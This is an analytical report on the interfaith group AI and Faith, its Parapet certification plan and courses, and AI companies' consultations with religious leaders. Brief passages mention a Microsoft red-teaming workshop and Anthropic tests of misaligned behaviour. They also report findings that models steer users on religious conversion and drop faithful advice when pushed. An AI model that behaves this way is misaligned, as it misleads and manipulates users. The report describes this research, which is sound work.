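| Utility and justice | Does it meet a real need or create a dependency? Does it widen the digital divide? | Can members with old phones or little English use it? |
| Stewardship and sustainability | Does it put long-term sustainability ahead of efficiency? | Would a smaller model, which uses less energy, do the job? |
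| Transparency and accountability | Is it clear that the tool is not human, and who answers for its mistakes? | Do users know who reads their requests, and who acts if one of them mentions suicide? |

The last row is the easiest to test, because an assessor can ask the chatbot whether it is human and ask the company who is responsible for it. The first row is much harder, because Christians disagree about theology. A Pentecostal and a Presbyterian might mark the same answer about healing differently, so Parapet would have to either choose a doctrine or check only that an app follows the one its maker claims. The second option seems more workable, but it would let through teaching that many Christians consider false.

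TRUST also helps answer whether religion adds anything to secular AI ethics. McGrath compared six secular frameworks with five religious ones and found a lot of overlap. The religious ones added moral responsibility before God, spiritual formation and care for creation, among other things. A secular auditor could therefore handle most of the table. Churches would need a Christian certifier mainly for theology and people's relationship with God, where it is hardest to define a pass.

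At the World Evangelical Alliance's assembly in Seoul in October 2025, McGrath and Osborn demonstrated TRUST-GPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with the framework written into its instructions. It takes a developer through the five items to find problems. That could be useful during design, but it falls well short of an independent audit because the developer supplies the facts and a language model evaluates them.

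### Who would certify whom

An independent nonprofit run by a consortium would handle certification, assessing companies and ministries that make AI tools. Churches would look for its seal when choosing a tool. At a two-day planning meeting in Dallas in October 2025, one participant said his father only wanted to know whether an app had the "Parapet seal of approval".

The name came from a devotional at the meeting. Deuteronomy 22:8 requires anyone who builds a house to put a parapet around the roof, so that nobody falls off and leaves the builder guilty of bloodshed. Roofs in the ancient Near East were flat, and people lived on them. The verse fits the project well because it takes use of the roof as given and makes the builder responsible for people's safety there.

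AI and Faith's *Building a Parapet* calls the main obstacle the "big rocks" problem. Large ministries and denominations want a credible certificate before they commit, but the certificate will not be credible until some of them have joined. The group proposes starting with a free self-assessment, the first of four levels, and then having selected partners pilot the stricter levels. It also wants ten large organizations as founding partners. A note at the end of the article credits "Digital Claude" with the first draft.

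The early candidates for founding partner included Gloo, which sells AI tools to Christian developers. Gloo and FiveQ, which combines other companies' apps for churches, both sent people to the planning meeting. Their experience would make the standards more practical, but companies that want certificates would be helping to decide what a certificate requires. That is hard to reconcile with Brenner's own distrust of AI developers. The independent nonprofit would need the power to fail a founding partner's product.

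### Where Parapet stands

Parapet is behind its original schedule. According to the first project page, it was to run from October 2023 through 2026. The Dallas group later planned to release the self-assessment within three to six months, or by about April 2026, and all four levels within 18 months, or by about April 2027. Whether the self-assessment came out on time is unclear. In July 2026, AI and Faith's *Projects* still described the standards and the audit as yet to be created, and named no certified app.

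The idea has some support among Christian developers. In 2026 more than 650 people attended the Missional AI Summit in Santa Clara, the main conference for makers of Christian AI apps. Samuel Chiang of the World Evangelical Alliance, a keynote speaker, recommended TRUST from the stage, though he also advises AI and Faith's board on strategy. Shaw, who closed the conference, said developers should turn their values into standards instead of only making statements.

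Brenner was pleased with the talks, but in AI and Faith's *2026 Missional AI Summit Features Strong Focus on Responsibility* (2026), he called for "specific methodologies and metrics" to gauge how well developers build responsibility and care into their products. This resembles his criticism of the Southern Baptists' statement in 2019. The call for metrics also applies to his own project, which after more than two years had a framework and test questions but no published measurements. He added an "even more vital" goal, to consider how the apps fit with spiritual formation through the Holy Spirit, but did not suggest how to measure that.

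### Why start with Christian tools?

AI and Faith is an interfaith organization, but it is building a standard for one religion, Christianity. It calls the standard "a potential model for all faiths", and there are practical reasons to begin with Christians. Evangelicals already had a market in ministry apps, a conference for the people who make them and an accrediting body to copy, ECFA. Brenner also wrote in 2023 that people in the industry had asked for standards.

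The choice also fits his kind of pluralism. An assessor cannot check theological alignment without first choosing a theology, and a single standard for every religion would have to drop that item or make it so vague that any app would pass. Muslims or Jews could keep the IEEE half and write their own version of the rest. But AI and Faith has not announced a second version, so for now its interfaith network is mostly helping evangelicals.

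Baylor University announced in *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) that it had joined three other religious universities, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva, to test how AI models handle religion. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that the consortium's first three studies found that the models tend to leave out religious perspectives when users need them most, and that they subtly steer people who ask about conversion toward some faiths and away from others.

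Their work shows that people from several religions can measure something together if they do not have to agree on which answers are true. It also covers the general-purpose models that most people use. Parapet would certify specialist Christian apps, so it would not protect a grieving churchgoer who asks ChatGPT about heaven.

### Courses for churches and mosques

AI and Faith's work with congregations has included Muslims from the start. In October 2025 it announced a project with the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank that studies the security risks of new technology. The two organizations would write one course on AI for evangelical churches and another for mosques. IST (2025) explained that religious leaders are among the most trusted people in many communities and often want to talk about AI, but lack good materials.

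By November 2026, both courses were available free on the website of *Religious Voices and Responsible AI*, a project of AI and Faith and IST. Each has five units. The Christian course includes a study guide, a moderator's guide and videos that apply scripture to ethical questions. The Muslim course includes a handbook, a facilitator's guide and slides. The recommended time per unit is one to two hours for the Christian course and an hour and a half to two hours for the Muslim course, so a group could finish either in five weekly meetings or a long weekend.

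Participants learn the technical basics of AI and discuss it in light of their own religion. The subjects include knowledge and truth, accountability and justice, and the safety of fast-advancing systems, according to IST's *Meet the Religious Voices and Responsible AI Steering Committee* (2026). The project also addresses the risk of placing "undue hope in systems we do not fully understand", which resembles Brenner's reading of Isaiah on idols. The scholars behind the courses include Ali-Reza Bhojani, who teaches Islamic ethics at the University of Birmingham, and Kutter Callaway, a theologian at Fuller Theological Seminary.

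In the fifth unit, the group decides how to apply what it has learned. The organizers expect members to reach different conclusions and encourage them to take their views to their families, their neighbours and public officials. This approach accurately reflects how much believers disagree, but it also makes the course unlikely to produce the organized pressure Brenner had in mind when he talked about the "big levers of faith".

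The website thanks eight local partners for testing the courses but names only seven:

- Gateway City Church, San Jose
- IMAN Center, Kirkland, Washington
- Lake Avenue Church, Pasadena
- Lighthouse Mosque, Oakland
- Reflection Church, Pasadena
- Uncommon Voices Collective, Pasadena
- Zaytuna College, Berkeley

The only result the organizers report is that feedback from these groups helped them set the length of the units. They do not say how many people took part, what they learned or whether any of them later contacted a legislator or a company. The partners may also have been more receptive than a typical congregation, since Jawad Khaki of the IMAN Center sits on the project's steering committee. In early November the website was still set to keep search engines from listing it, so the organizers may not have started promoting the courses. IST's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* expresses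 hope of adding other religions and regions later.

### Money and staff

AI and Faith took in about $14,200 in 2022, too little to pay for this work. After Brenner gave up daily management at the end of 2023, Osborn ran the organization jointly with research director Mark Graves and Elias Kruger, whose nonprofit AI Theology had just merged with it. Brenner stayed on as chair and continued to handle outreach and networking, which he considers his strength.

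In April 2025 the Murdock Trust, a foundation in Washington state, gave AI and Faith $360,000 for staff, which let it hire Cootsona that autumn as its first full-time executive director. Cootsona is a Presbyterian minister and lecturer in comparative religion who had already directed $4.6 million in grants elsewhere. The trust is paying the grant over three years in decreasing amounts, so AI and Faith must raise more of his salary from other donors each year. In 2025 about a dozen individuals gave between $2,500 and $25,000 each.

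The Future of Life Institute funds the courses separately, through a grant of almost $500,000 that AI and Faith shares with IST. Brenner does not say how they divide it. The institute is a nonprofit best known for its warnings about advanced AI, and it has its own program to involve religious groups in the subject. Cootsona also planned to work on courses in 2026 alongside a Presbyterian synod that had a grant from OpenAI. Neither grant is evidence that a funder shaped the content, but since Brenner asks secular ethicists where their values come from, congregations could fairly ask who paid for their study guide.

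### How Brenner thinks influence works

In his 2025 year-end essay for AI and Faith, Brenner uses a drawing of a machine to explain how these projects fit together. Small gears representing Experts, partner organizations and staff turn five larger gears, which represent sectors of society. The five gears are meant to turn the largest one, which represents the worldwide debate on AI ethics.

Within the sectors, he wants to reach people at three levels, and he thinks each level has its own speed:

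- Global leaders in religion, business and culture move slowly and in repeated rounds, though they feel some urgency about AI. AI and Faith reaches them through its Experts' reputations and contacts.
- Technology professionals move fast. They need standards they can measure their products against.
- Local religious leaders and their congregations move at "the slower speed of inclusion". They need courses.

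The advice to treat these groups differently is sensible, but AI and Faith's own projects have not progressed at the speeds of their audiences. Its standards for fast-moving technologists were still unfinished after almost three years, while its courses for slow-moving congregations took about one year. The courses had a large grant and a partner with paid staff, which probably mattered more than how quickly the audience moves.

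According to Brenner's essay, AI and Faith held 24 internal gatherings, released 25 podcast episodes and published more than three dozen original articles in 2025. It also recruited 25 Experts and six partner organizations that year. This is a lot of work for a group with so few paid staff, and it shows that the volunteers are active, which the membership totals alone did not show.

The figures give little indication of the group's influence. The gatherings were mainly for existing members, and Brenner does not report how many people listened to the podcast or read the articles. He comes closest to claiming an outside effect when he credits two of the group's advisers, both Microsoft employees, with helping to bring about the company's religious outreach program, but it is hard to separate their work as advisers from their jobs at Microsoft. One of Cootsona's goals for 2026 was to track the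 impact of the publications and podcasts, which suggests that AI and Faith did not yet know it.

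## AI companies consult religious leaders, 2025 and 2026

In 2023 Brenner complained that governments and the UN were largely leaving religious groups out of their discussions of AI. By 2026 several of the largest AI companies were asking religious leaders for advice. Some of these leaders belonged to AI and Faith, and two of the group's advisers had started one of the consultation programs at Microsoft.

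### Microsoft's Technology for Religious Empowerment

Brenner described the Microsoft program in AI and Faith's *Community and Insights Shared in our Seattle Experts Dinner in September* (2025), after about thirty Experts and friends had met near the company's main campus. Ben Olsen and Glen Weyl, the two advisers, had launched it to learn what religious communities want from technology now and what they hope for later. Brenner reported three early results:

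- a study of religious leaders' views of AI by Nina Lutz, a research intern
- a four-week hackathon, in which software developers volunteered to build applications that religious organizations had proposed, including one from AI and Faith
- the Faith, Family and Technology Network, a coalition that spans several religions and the political spectrum

Microsoft Research's *Technology for Religious Empowerment* (2025) reports that Lutz consulted 48 people from 11 faiths. They wanted technology to extend religious experience without replacing it, and to protect communities that meet in person. Microsoft also ran a "red teaming" workshop, in which Seattle-area faith leaders tried to make an AI model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. The leaders were chosen because they care for people in crisis, and they found new vulnerabilities. Microsoft does not say what these were or whether it fixed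 them, and it names no product that it changed.

The company calls its work with religious communities "a business imperative". Brenner predicted this when he called believers a big lever because companies want to sell to them. But a company with that motive will mostly try to serve religious customers better, and it has much less reason to give up a profitable product because a rabbi or an imam objects.

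### Anthropic's constitution and its meetings

In 2023 Brenner asked who wrote Anthropic's constitution. The company replaced it in January 2026, and Brian Green, one of Brenner's Experts, reviewed the new document, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *The Priest Inside Anthropic's A.I.* Anthropic also thanks Paul Tighe, a Catholic bishop who works at the Vatican, in the acknowledgments. Taboada Castillo reports in *Is AI Claude christian?* that Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, wanted a Catholic view of the company's work and met Tighe informally.

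Green told the National Catholic Reporter that the constitution takes "very much a virtue ethics perspective". It is meant to get the model to see itself as a good decision maker and then act like one, because no list of rules could cover every case. It is unclear which passages, if any, Anthropic changed on religious reviewers' advice.

Anthropic held a meeting at its San Francisco headquarters on March 30 and 31. Greg Cootsona, AI and Faith's executive director, attended with fourteen other Christian scholars and described the meeting in AI and Faith's *Near the Room Where it Happens*. Brenner later wrote that Green and David Zvi Kalman also attended the first such meeting. Kalman is a scholar of Judaism, so either he attended a different session or Cootsona's description of the group is slightly inaccurate.

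One question was how Claude should answer a user who might harm himself. In an earlier discussion, a Catholic had suggested telling him that he is a child of God and that repentance offers a way back. A Buddhist had said that the problem is attachment, and that people have no soul. Somebody proposed training Claude to integrate both answers. Cootsona "wondered how this could be accomplished", with good reason, since the two answers conflict over whether people have a soul.

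Cootsona was impressed and remembers someone at Anthropic saying, "We can't answer these big questions ourselves." Green also thought the staff were sincere, but he told Scientific American (*The pope is warning about AI*) that some sessions were awkward and that people were unsure what to do with the advice.

In May, Anthropic published its own account, *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*. The company had consulted clergy, ethicists and other thinkers from more than 15 groups, some religious and some cross-cultural. It wanted to know how good character forms and holds up under pressure, and said it did not intend to align Claude with any one tradition.

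The statement reports one practical result. Participants in one session had discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience for someone under pressure to do wrong. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use it just before consequential actions. When Anthropic built the tool into the model's decision process, misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests.

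This is the best evidence so far that the consultations affected anything technical, but it is weak evidence that religion contributed, because the idea came from a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation. Anthropic also does not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder rather than from pausing, and it did not say that it had added the tool to any released model.

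### The New York roundtable

On April 30, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies met religious leaders in New York for the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable. The Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities organized it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the participants included Hindu, Sikh, Baha'i, Jewish, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint representatives. Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who went into British politics, wants the series to produce a set of principles that companies will follow. The covenant would be voluntary and have no legal force.

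Brenner had long argued that secular institutions listen better when religions approach them together, and this meeting came close to what he had in mind. But the published accounts mention neither him nor AI and Faith, and neither appears to have commented on the meeting. The accounts also don't report that OpenAI or Anthropic committed to changing any product.

### The pope's encyclical

On May 25, Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter) of about 40,000 words on AI. In it, he calls for AI to be "disarmed". Scientific American explains that he is rejecting the assumption that whoever has technical power also has the right to govern, not the technology itself. In a piece for AI and Faith, also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, the theologian Ted Peters quotes the pope's warning against an outlook that "promises a purely technical form of salvation".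 Brenner had made a similar point about uploading minds in 2023.

The encyclical also recommends "digital sobriety", or restraint in using technology designed to capture attention. Two staff members at IST, AI and Faith's partner on its courses, discussed the idea with leaders of several faiths. Vish and Khan (2026) write in *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* that the idea made sense to both of them, a Christian and a Muslim. They also saw that it is limited because it treats AI use as a personal choice, when AI use also calls for national and global policy.

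Olah spoke at the presentation, and Anthropic published his speech as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026). He said that every leading AI lab, including his own, works under commercial, geopolitical and personal pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing, so labs need critics who do not share those pressures. He asked the Church for help with three questions: how to share AI's gains with the world's poor, what a flourishing life would look like once AI is everywhere, and what AI models are. He said his team has found internal states in the models that work like joy, fear and grief, and that he does not know what this means. He did not announce any change at Anthropic or offer outside critics any power over its decisions.

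Brenner, AI and Faith's founder and by then its "board chair emeritus", responded in June in the organization's *Of Epics and Epochs*. He called the presentation "epic" and said the encyclical "profoundly supports" AI and Faith's founding premise, that the great questions of AI ethics are also the great questions of life. He listed Experts who had taken part in the Vatican's discussions of AI since 2019 and had helped write two books for a research group under Vatican auspices. Their early involvement does not show that they influenced the encyclical's text.

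The encyclical gives stronger support to Brenner's claim that AI raises old religious questions than to his claim that religions should speak together. The pope spoke for one church, and he had an AI company's co-founder on the stage with him. A religion with 1.4 billion members and a single leader can get attention on its own, but Sikhs and Baha'is may need joint events like the one in New York.

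### Is religion a set of rules?

Several scholars think the companies have misunderstood what they are asking for. In *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion*, an Associated Press report (Fauria, 2026), Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, objects to treating religion as a rule book whose moral principles anyone can extract and reuse. Doctrine, ritual and relationships matter too, and people practise their religions in messy ways. The rule-book picture comes from religions centred on scripture, in practice the Abrahamic ones (Judaism, Christianity and Islam). A company that relies on it may favour those three and distort the others.

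This objection only partly applies to Anthropic's new constitution, because the constitution aims at character more than rules. But the reminder tool is a good example of what Keane fears. Anthropic kept the reminder but left out the mentor, who knows the person she advises and will still be there next week.

The university consortium found that models already favour some religions when people ask about converting. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* by having a simulated user ask 20 models about conversions in both directions, across 182 pairings of religions. Grok 4.20 was the most lopsided. The study does not show whether consulting religious leaders reduces or increases this favouritism.

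Brenner told the Beatrice Institute that Christianity adds to its Jewish foundation a personal relationship with God, based on grace, so he does not see his own religion as a rule book. He also wants members of every faith to speak "in a full-throated way". Keane could accept that, but Brenner's favourite example of interfaith agreement is that Jewish and Muslim fellows both base ethics on law, which is the Abrahamic pattern Keane describes. And AI and Faith's largest projects, Parapet and the two congregational courses, serve only Christians and Muslims.

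### The category of "world religions"

Tomoko Masuzawa, who wrote *The Invention of World Religions*, questions the list of religions itself. She told Fauria that "all these categories were not native" and that the people who practised what are now called Buddhism and Hinduism did not see them as clearly bounded traditions before European scholars arrived.

Brenner is more open to Masuzawa's criticism because he talks of "five religions" that cover three quarters of humanity, and his 2025 year-end report for AI and Faith refers to "our five faith traditions". His practical defence is that an organization can only hold so many groups together, and he says he does not mean to exclude the others. Hundreds of millions of people also call themselves Hindus today, wherever the label came from. But Masuzawa's point still matters when companies choose whom to invite. If a company asks one Hindu for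 "the Hindu view" of AI, it may hear from a scholar of Sanskrit texts and learn little about how most Hindus live.

The same problem weakens Brenner's phrase "ancient wisdom". Many of the texts are ancient, but believers have kept reinterpreting them and often disagree about what the texts mean now. Olah used similar language at the Vatican when he spoke of questions that religious traditions "have carried for millennia".

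### Separate chatbots for separate faiths

Paolo Carozza, a Notre Dame law professor who sits on Meta's Oversight Board, welcomed the encyclical as "a defining document for our era", Fortune (2026) reports. But he told Fauria he fears that AI will mix traditions until it "makes sense of none of it". He said living traditions do learn from one another, but organically. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view, which gives Carozza some reason to worry. The scholars at the University of Oxford likewise expect that imposing "a bland uniformity" on people who reason differently about morals would fail.

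Brenner had the same fear in 2023, which is why he preferred separate chatbots for separate traditions. He told Huizinga that developers would have to choose each one's training material carefully. He thought these chatbots could help people with their first questions about a faith, because a chatbot feels safe and you can turn it off. He also expected some people to welcome a blended religion, and thought both separate and blended chatbots would exist.

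Kadous, Olsen and colleagues (2026), in *FaithfulBench*, tested a cheaper way to get what he wanted. Olsen is the AI and Faith adviser who helped start Microsoft's program, and Kalman is also a co-author. They gave five general-purpose models 555 personal dilemmas, drawn from seven religious traditions and a secular one used for comparison. Each model answered under three conditions:

1. It knew nothing about the user's religion.
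2. One line said that the user was a practising member of a particular tradition.
3. It received a guide to counselling in that tradition, about a page long.

The user then pushed for a more convenient answer. Two AI judges scored the advice from −1 (against the user's tradition) to +1 (faithful to it). The gap between the best-served and worst-served traditions was 0.55 points in the first condition, 0.31 in the second and 0.23 in the third. One line was usually enough to get a faithful first answer, but the models often abandoned it when the user pushed. They did so less often with the guide.

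In one test, a Catholic asked whether to agree to an assisted death for his dying father. Given one line stating the user's faith, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra recommended palliative care and a priest, and scored +1. When the user asked it to set religion aside, its answer gave the father's own choice "very great weight" under certain conditions, and its score fell to −1.

These results suggest that a general-purpose model with a page of instructions could do much of what Brenner wanted from separate chatbots, though *FaithfulBench* did not test specialist chatbots. Its scoring is also debatable, because the Catholic user had asked for a secular answer and many people would say the model was right to give one. Keane could object to judging religions by their texts, as the test does.

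Separate chatbots would not settle disagreements within a religion either. Kadous and colleagues compared seven Protestant traditions and found that their practical advice matched on 78% of everyday questions. On the rest, a Protestant chatbot would have to favor some traditions' advice over others', or each denomination would need its own chatbot.

Brenner answers Carozza well about chatbots, but his answer fits badly with his strategy for influencing companies. He wants religions to lead with the points they agree on, and a company that hears only those points will learn something close to Altman's weighted average.

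### The companies' motives

People who want stronger regulation have different concerns. Rumman Chowdhury, who had called the companies' interest in religion a distraction, told the Associated Press that Silicon Valley once expected to find universal principles of ethics. She thinks it has since learned that there are none and may now be using religion to deal with the grey areas. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects that the discussion takes for granted that companies will build these systems, when people should first ask whether they want them at all.

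According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can AI be a 'Child of God'?*, some of the Christians at Anthropic's March meeting at first wondered whether the company, then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of AI, was looking for political allies. Green and other Catholic scholars did file a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government, but they may simply have agreed with the company's position.

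Green rejects the charge of "ethics washing" and says the staff were sincere. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, told Scientific American that it may make more sense to judge companies by their actions and incentives. Olah's speech supports her, because he said that those incentives affect even people who mean well. Wagman (2026) takes his admission as a reason for governments to ask what the Vatican and Silicon Valley know that they do not.

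Brenner's 2023 views withstand these critics' objections well. He already distrusted AI developers and wanted more regulation, and he told Huizinga that "we don't have to take what's on offer". That is close to Baker's position. He is much gentler with Anthropic in his 2026 essay. He ends it by quoting Olah's request for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing", but neither Brenner nor Cootsona, in his account of the March meeting, names anything Anthropic has done wrong.
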